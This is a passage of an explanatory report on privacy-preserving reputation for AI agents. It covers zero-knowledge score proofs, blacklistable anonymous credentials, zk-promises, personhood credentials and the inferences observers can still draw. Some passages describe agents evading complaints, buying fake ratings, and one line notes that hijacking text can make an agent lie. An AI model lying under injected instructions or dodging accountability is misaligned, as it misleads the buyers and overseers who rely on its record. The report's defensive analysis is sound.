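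People in this scenario can't easily opt out. If a citizen's agent withholds data to avoid a bad label, the government's agents may treat the gap as suspicious. If people apply for fewer benefits because they distrust the system, the government may interpret this as a fall in need and cut the budget. Darius and colleagues expect wealthier and more technically skilled citizens to isolate their agents from other sources of data about them. People who depend on housing aid or school grants can't do this, because each programme creates records that other offices may later use to assess their risk.

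The scenario is conceptual. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents like these, and they didn't simulate one. They extrapolate from simpler systems, mainly SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud until a court stopped it in 2020. SyRI was used only in poor neighbourhoods, and people didn't learn that it had flagged them. The case supports the claim that hidden risk labels can harm people who have little chance to contest them. It doesn't show that agents would develop a shared score by themselves, because officials chose to build SyRI and connect its data.

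Laboratory results are mixed. The agents in RepuNet passed on their opinions of each other, but these were mostly praise, so a bad label might spread less readily than Darius and colleagues fear. But a government would instruct its fraud-detection agents to look for negative information.

The AI Act's ban may be hard to apply to a score that emerges this way. Each office could defend its own assessment as a lawful check for a specific purpose, and no single office would have produced the combined result. Requiring every label to carry its source, date and reasons would be a more practical safeguard. An agent that received the same warning from three offices could then see that all three had copied it from one assessment, and the applicant would know which office to challenge.

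## Proving a good record without revealing it

Claire wants buyers to trust her translation agent without letting them see whom it has worked for or link it to her medical appointments. Cryptography can give her much of this by letting the agent prove one fact about its record, such as a score of at least 90, while hiding the rest. *Reputation in Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, an early paper on the subject, argued that despite seeming hostile to privacy, reputation can protect it by controlling what others learn about people who use pseudonyms. Cryptographic methods hide a record well while an agent uses it, but they do much less to make the record accurate or to protect an agent that declines to prove anything.

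### How an agent proves that its score is high enough

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It fixes a number that nobody else can read and that its owner can't change afterwards. A common version, the Pedersen commitment, is

*C* = *vG* + *rH*

where *v* is the score and *r* is a random number that hides it. *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve, where adding points is easy but working backwards from a sum is infeasible. Suppose Claire's agent has a score of 93 and a buyer requires at least 90:

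1. The agent sends *C*, which reveals nothing about the score because *r* is random.
2. The buyer subtracts 90*G* from *C*. The result is a commitment to *v* − 90, which is 3, although the buyer can't see that.
3. The agent commits separately to each of the 32 binary digits of this difference. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number from step 2.
4. The buyer checks these proofs. If the score were 85, the difference would be −5, which in this arithmetic wraps round to a number more than 70 digits long. It wouldn't fit into 32 binary digits, so the agent couldn't complete step 3.

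A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) measured a compact version that takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to check, and is 608 bytes long. Each proof includes a one-time number, the job, and the names of both agents, so nobody can reuse it for another deal. This version hides the agent's score but not its identity.

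The buyer also needs to know that the agent didn't make up the 93, so whoever keeps the ratings has to sign the commitment. If the agent showed every buyer the same signed commitment, buyers who compared records could tell they had dealt with the same agent. With an anonymous credential, the agent proves in zero knowledge that it holds such a signature, and each proof looks different. *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Reputation Systems* (Gurtler and Goldberg, 2021), a survey of 42 systems, treats hiding the exact score and preventing observers from linking two uses of it as separate goals, and a system can achieve one without the other.

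### Complaints that the holder would rather lose

Signed credentials work well for good ratings because the holder wants to collect them. Bad ratings are harder to record. If an anonymous agent delivers a bad translation, the buyer doesn't know whose score to lower, and the agent has no reason to collect the complaint. It could keep using its earlier credential.

Tsang, Au and colleagues (2010), in *BLAC*, solved this problem for bans. In their system of blacklistable anonymous credentials, a "group manager" enrols each user once and issues a credential containing a secret number *x*, which even the manager doesn't know. On each visit to a service, the user's software picks a random number *s* and computes a tag

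*t* = *H*(*s*, service)^*x*

where *H* is a function that scrambles its input. The service keeps *s* and *t* as a ticket. Nobody without *x* can tell whether two tickets came from the same user. If the service later finds that the user misbehaved, it adds the ticket to a blocklist. On the next visit, the user has to prove that *x* did not produce any ticket on the list. A blocked user can't do this, so the service turns the user away without learning who it is.

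The service can also allow a few strikes before blocking someone, and can forgive a user by removing a ticket. Users can't hide a complaint because the proof has to cover the whole list, but this also makes the method slow. On a desktop computer of the time, a login took 0.06 seconds with an empty list and 1.19 seconds with 400 entries. At that rate, a list of 10,000 would take about 28 seconds. Newer computers would be faster, but logins would still get slower with each complaint on the list, even one about another user.

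*BLACR* (Au, Kapadia and Susilo, 2012) added reputation scores, so users could prove their weighted complaints stayed below a limit, but users still had to check the whole list. PEREA, another successor to BLAC, checks only a user's most recent visits, so the length of the list doesn't matter. However, a complaint has no effect if it arrives after the user has made too many further visits. An agent that does hundreds of small jobs in an afternoon could escape complaints this way unless the service limited how often it could log in.

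*Scored Anonymous Credentials* describes a choice between work that grows with the blocklist and a requirement to judge every session promptly and in order. It proposes storing open sessions with provisional scores in each credential. Services can then judge sessions in any order, and a backlog affects only the users whose sessions are waiting.

### A score that an anonymous agent can't freeze

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, go further and let others raise or lower an anonymous user's score. Their main example is an anonymous Wikipedia editor, but the same steps would work for Claire's agent. Suppose it has 120 points:

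1. *Opening a record.* A registrar checks that Claire has no other record. Her agent creates a file with its score, a list of open jobs and a random serial number, and posts a commitment to the file on a public bulletin board.
2. *Setting the terms.* A buyer asks for a score above 100 and a check for complaints within the past 24 hours.
3. *Proving.* The agent adds a random ticket for the new job to its file, chooses a new serial number and posts a commitment to the new version. It reveals the old serial number and proves that the old version is on the board, that the file meets both of the buyer's terms, and that it has added the ticket.
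4. *Checking.* The board's operator verifies the proof and rejects any serial number that somebody has already revealed, so the agent can't return to an older version with a better score. The buyer verifies the proof too, and keeps the ticket.
5. *Complaining.* The buyer discovers that half the translation is nonsense. It posts the ticket on a second board with an encrypted instruction to deduct 30 points. No other buyer can use this ticket.
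6. *Catching up.* The agent goes through its list and proves, for each ticket, either that nobody has posted it or that it has applied the change. Its score falls to 90. It can't skip the bad ticket, because only a complete pass through the list updates the time of its last check.

An agent that refuses to carry out step 6 soon fails the 24-hour test in step 3. It can ignore the complaint only by giving up its record. The parties learn different things:

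| Party | Learns | Doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Who Claire is, if it checks her identity | Which jobs her agent takes |
| Buyer | That some registered agent meets its terms | The exact score, earlier clients, or whether it has hired this agent before |
| Board operator | That somebody has updated a record, and when | Whose record it was, or what a rating said |
| Claire's agent | Its full score and open jobs | – |

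Proving that a score was high enough and recently checked took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer, and the server verified the proof in 2.8 milliseconds. Shih and colleagues estimate that one server could handle Wikipedia's 18 edits per second. They would let each ticket expire after a day, because when editors reverse an edit, they do so within five hours 90% of the time.

A day is too short a time for translation clients to complain, since a client might discover a leak months later. Each open ticket adds about a third of a second to a scan in one configuration. If an agent did 100 jobs a day and clients had 90 days to complain, it would have 9,000 open tickets, and the daily scan would take about 50 minutes if scan time kept growing at the same rate. The agent would also have to store a list of those jobs until the tickets expired, and a hacker or a court that obtained the list could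 identify all the jobs.

The code exists, but it isn't ready for use. The notice on *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) describes the software as "full of security vulnerabilities" and intended only for measuring performance.

### One pseudonym per person in each setting

A banned agent could still return if Claire were able to open another record. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one identifier per arena. BLAC's formula can be adapted to do this without revealing who the person is, by leaving out the random number *s*. Then *x* always produces the same tag at one service and an unrelated tag at every other. Claire would have one lasting name among translation buyers and another at her clinic, and nobody could match the two without *x*.

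*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a system for people online. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, which proves that the holder is human. The holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, and services can't link the pseudonyms even if they cooperate with each other and with the issuer. A forum could then limit each person to one account, so that someone it banned couldn't return with a new one.

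The credential is meant to distinguish people from AI systems, so an agent couldn't obtain one for itself. But a marketplace could require a person's credential behind every agent and count all the agents behind one pseudonym as a single rater. Companies such as the Danish firm would need a different credential because they aren't people. A swindler could pay strangers to lend their credentials, and hiding the holders' identities would make this harder to detect.

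*Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (2025) looks at how people would use these credentials and how to balance security with usability and trust. It describes one system that recognises people by their irises and uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep them anonymous.

A lasting pseudonym still lets a service follow everything that Claire's agent does there. In *Decentralized reputation*, Dimitriou binds many pseudonyms to a single reputation token, so an honest participant can change names and keep a good record. Claire's agent could use a new name for each client, but buyers would then have to rely on the token to carry over bad ratings too.

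### Private routes through a credit network

The systems described so far prove something about one agent's record. A trust graph also contains relationships between agents, and limits based on maximum flow depend on the capacity of each edge. AgentValve makes these capacities public because independent "pathfinders" have to rebuild the graph from the blockchain to find a route for a payment. A competitor could use the same data to see whom the purchasing agent trusts, and with how much money.

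The same problem arises in credit networks, where people pay each other through chains of credit instead of transferring money directly. Zhang and colleagues cite PrivPay and SilentWhispers as systems that keep such payments private, and SpeedyMurmurs as a faster way to find private routes. A similar method might let the purchasing agent confirm that a $5 payment can reach a translator without learning which agents connect them.

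But the result of a payment can reveal information about other deals. In the earlier example, A could send D at most $8. If $8 goes through one day and only $3 the next, A can infer that somebody has probably reserved $5 of the capacity for another deal, even if A can't see any edges. A network could hide this by rejecting some payments at random or reporting less capacity than it has, but honest agents would then lose sales.

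### What observers can still work out

Exact average scores can reveal individual ratings. Suppose Claire's agent publishes an average of 93 from nine ratings, and after its next job the average falls to 84. The nine ratings add up to 837 and the ten to 840, so the new client must have given it a 3. Anyone who knows who that client was now knows which rating they gave. Gurtler and Goldberg give this kind of inference as a reason to show only whether a score is above a threshold.

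A threshold reveals less, but buyers still learn something when a score crosses it. If they see only that the agent passed at 90 before the job and failed afterwards, they can work out that the new rating was below 90. A buyer that can choose the threshold can also find any whole-number score from 0 to 100 with seven yes-or-no questions, if it knows the answers all come from the same agent. An agent should therefore refuse to answer repeated questions, or answer only for a few standard thresholds.

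Anonymity also depends on how many others could have given the same proof. Suppose 10,000 agents hold credentials and 3,000 of them score above 90. Proving a score above 90 then hides Claire's agent well. If the buyer also asks for technical Korean, 40 agents may remain, and if it asks for an owner in France as well, perhaps only Claire's agent remains. The proofs can therefore identify her in combination, even if each one works perfectly.

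A large registry doesn't guarantee that an agent has many others to hide among. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, but any that are placeholders can't prove a good record, so they don't help conceal an established agent that can.

Internet addresses and payment records can also undo the protection. Shih and colleagues assume that users connect through a service such as Tor, which hides their internet addresses. Claire's agent would need to hide its payments too, because x402 settlements show the recipient's wallet on a public ledger. If she used one wallet for all its work, clients could link the jobs without breaking any cryptography.

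### Who issues the record, and whether it is true

Cryptography can prevent an issuer from tracing a credential, but not from refusing to issue one. If most buyers require a credential from the same issuer, that issuer decides who can trade. It could also create credentials for agents it controls. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust. But if five issuers each give Claire a credential and a marketplace accepts them all, she can open five accounts. The marketplace has to limit how many issuers it accepts or find a way to detect duplicates.

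The dissertation *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* includes a method called zk-creds for deriving anonymous credentials from documents that governments have already issued, which could reduce the need for new issuers. This would help people who have the right documents, but everyone else would still depend on governments to issue them.

Lost credentials are another problem, because Claire could escape a ban if she could get a new credential just by reporting the old one lost. Tsang and colleagues suggest giving her a replacement that services can track for a period before she becomes fully anonymous again, with a longer period each time she asks. An honest person who loses a phone twice would therefore give up some privacy because others might cheat.

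A proof about a record doesn't show that the ratings in it are honest. A translator that bought two hundred high ratings could still give a valid proof that its average exceeds 90. Xiong and colleagues could expose suspicious reviewers on ERC-8004 only because the ratings and wallets were public, so a proof that hid the reviewers would also hide the fraud.

The same secrecy makes it hard to use personalised scores. A purchasing agent that trusts only its own partners' judgement learns little from a total that may include ratings from anyone. It could ask the translator to prove that at least three good ratings came from a list of agents it trusts. But the purchasing agent would then have to reveal its list, and a short list would nearly identify the translator's clients. Protecting the rated agent's privacy therefore makes fake ratings harder to guard against, unless somebody trustworthy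 filters the ratings before they enter the record.

Gopalakrishna calls the missing link "source integrity" and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources needed to produce proofs. He proposes using an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. The certificate and the proof refer to each other, so a buyer can check that a particular program read the score from its source. He tested this only with a mock certifying authority. Even with a real one, a buyer could verify where the score came from but would not know whether the raters were honest.

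### When an agent declines to prove anything

Cheap proofs weaken one of the best excuses for silence. In the earlier example of ten agents with qualities from 1 to 10, the weakest five stayed silent when disclosure cost 2. If a private proof costs almost nothing and reveals no clients, only the agent with quality 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its quality exactly. Cryptography can therefore make the unravelling of privacy worse, even though each proof reveals less than a full record.

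A single fixed threshold would limit this. Suppose agents can prove only that their quality is at least 6. Agents 6 to 10 do so, and buyers value each of them at the group's average of 8. Agents 1 to 5 can't, and buyers value them at 3. Nobody can tell the agents within either group apart. But agent 10 earns 8 instead of 10, so it would like to prove that it meets a higher threshold. If buyers accept such proofs, the group breaks up from the top as before.

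Somebody therefore has to decide which questions agents may answer. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs the list of permitted tests, mainly to stop a compromised agent from choosing an easy one. The same list could stop buyers from demanding ever more precise proofs. However, if a test applies to an action and the proof is missing, the system refuses the action.

Declining to give a proof can look even worse in BLAC, because users who find their own ticket on the blocklist disconnect without trying to prove anything. A service could easily assume that an honest user who left to protect their privacy was on the blocklist. Adler and colleagues similarly expect the lack of a personhood credential to help services spot deceptive accounts. That would work better if most honest people had credentials, but those who didn't want one would then face more pressure to get one.

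None of these designs comes with an experiment on how buyers treat agents that decline to give proof. Their treatment probably depends on the buyer's default. An agent that declines can still get small orders if the buyer allows them without proof, but not if the buyer programs its own agent to reject every missing proof.

### What exists for AI agents in 2026

Gopalakrishna has built a working gateway for agents within one organisation. It attaches proofs about private data to messages in A2A and in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, although neither protocol has a field for proofs. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. Software outside the language model checks the proof, so text that hijacks the agent can make it lie but can't get a false proof accepted. The gateway doesn't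 collect ratings, but it could carry a proof about a reputation score.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies a threshold to an agent's behaviour instead of its ratings. The agent proves that its output matches a repeat run closely enough, without showing either output. The proof takes 174 to 750 milliseconds to produce, depending on the amount of output. Only a named auditor can rely on it, which stops an agent from shopping for a lenient one. But Claire's agent also couldn't pass the proof on to a new buyer, who would have to trust the auditor's word.

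Other work is further from a private reputation system. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept for showing that an agent has permission to act, but not whether it acts well. *Beyond DNS* (2025), which describes an index of agents called NANDA, lists zero-knowledge credentials and decentralised trust scores as future work.

The new Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, on 9 November 2026. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential. CCTI wants to tie such data to its sources and let the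 supplier prove the claims without disclosing the records.

This addresses the gap that Gopalakrishna identified. It could especially help newcomers, because a firm with no ratings could still prove something relevant about itself. But CCTI is still developing the infrastructure, and it only hypothesizes that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not.

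The grant is part of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million that also funds open-source tools for negotiation and verification. The programme plans an "Arena" in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments and sell real products. Researchers could use the Arena to test CCTI's hypothesis by having the same agents negotiate with and without proofs. They could also measure what happens to a supplier that has a good record but declines to prove it.
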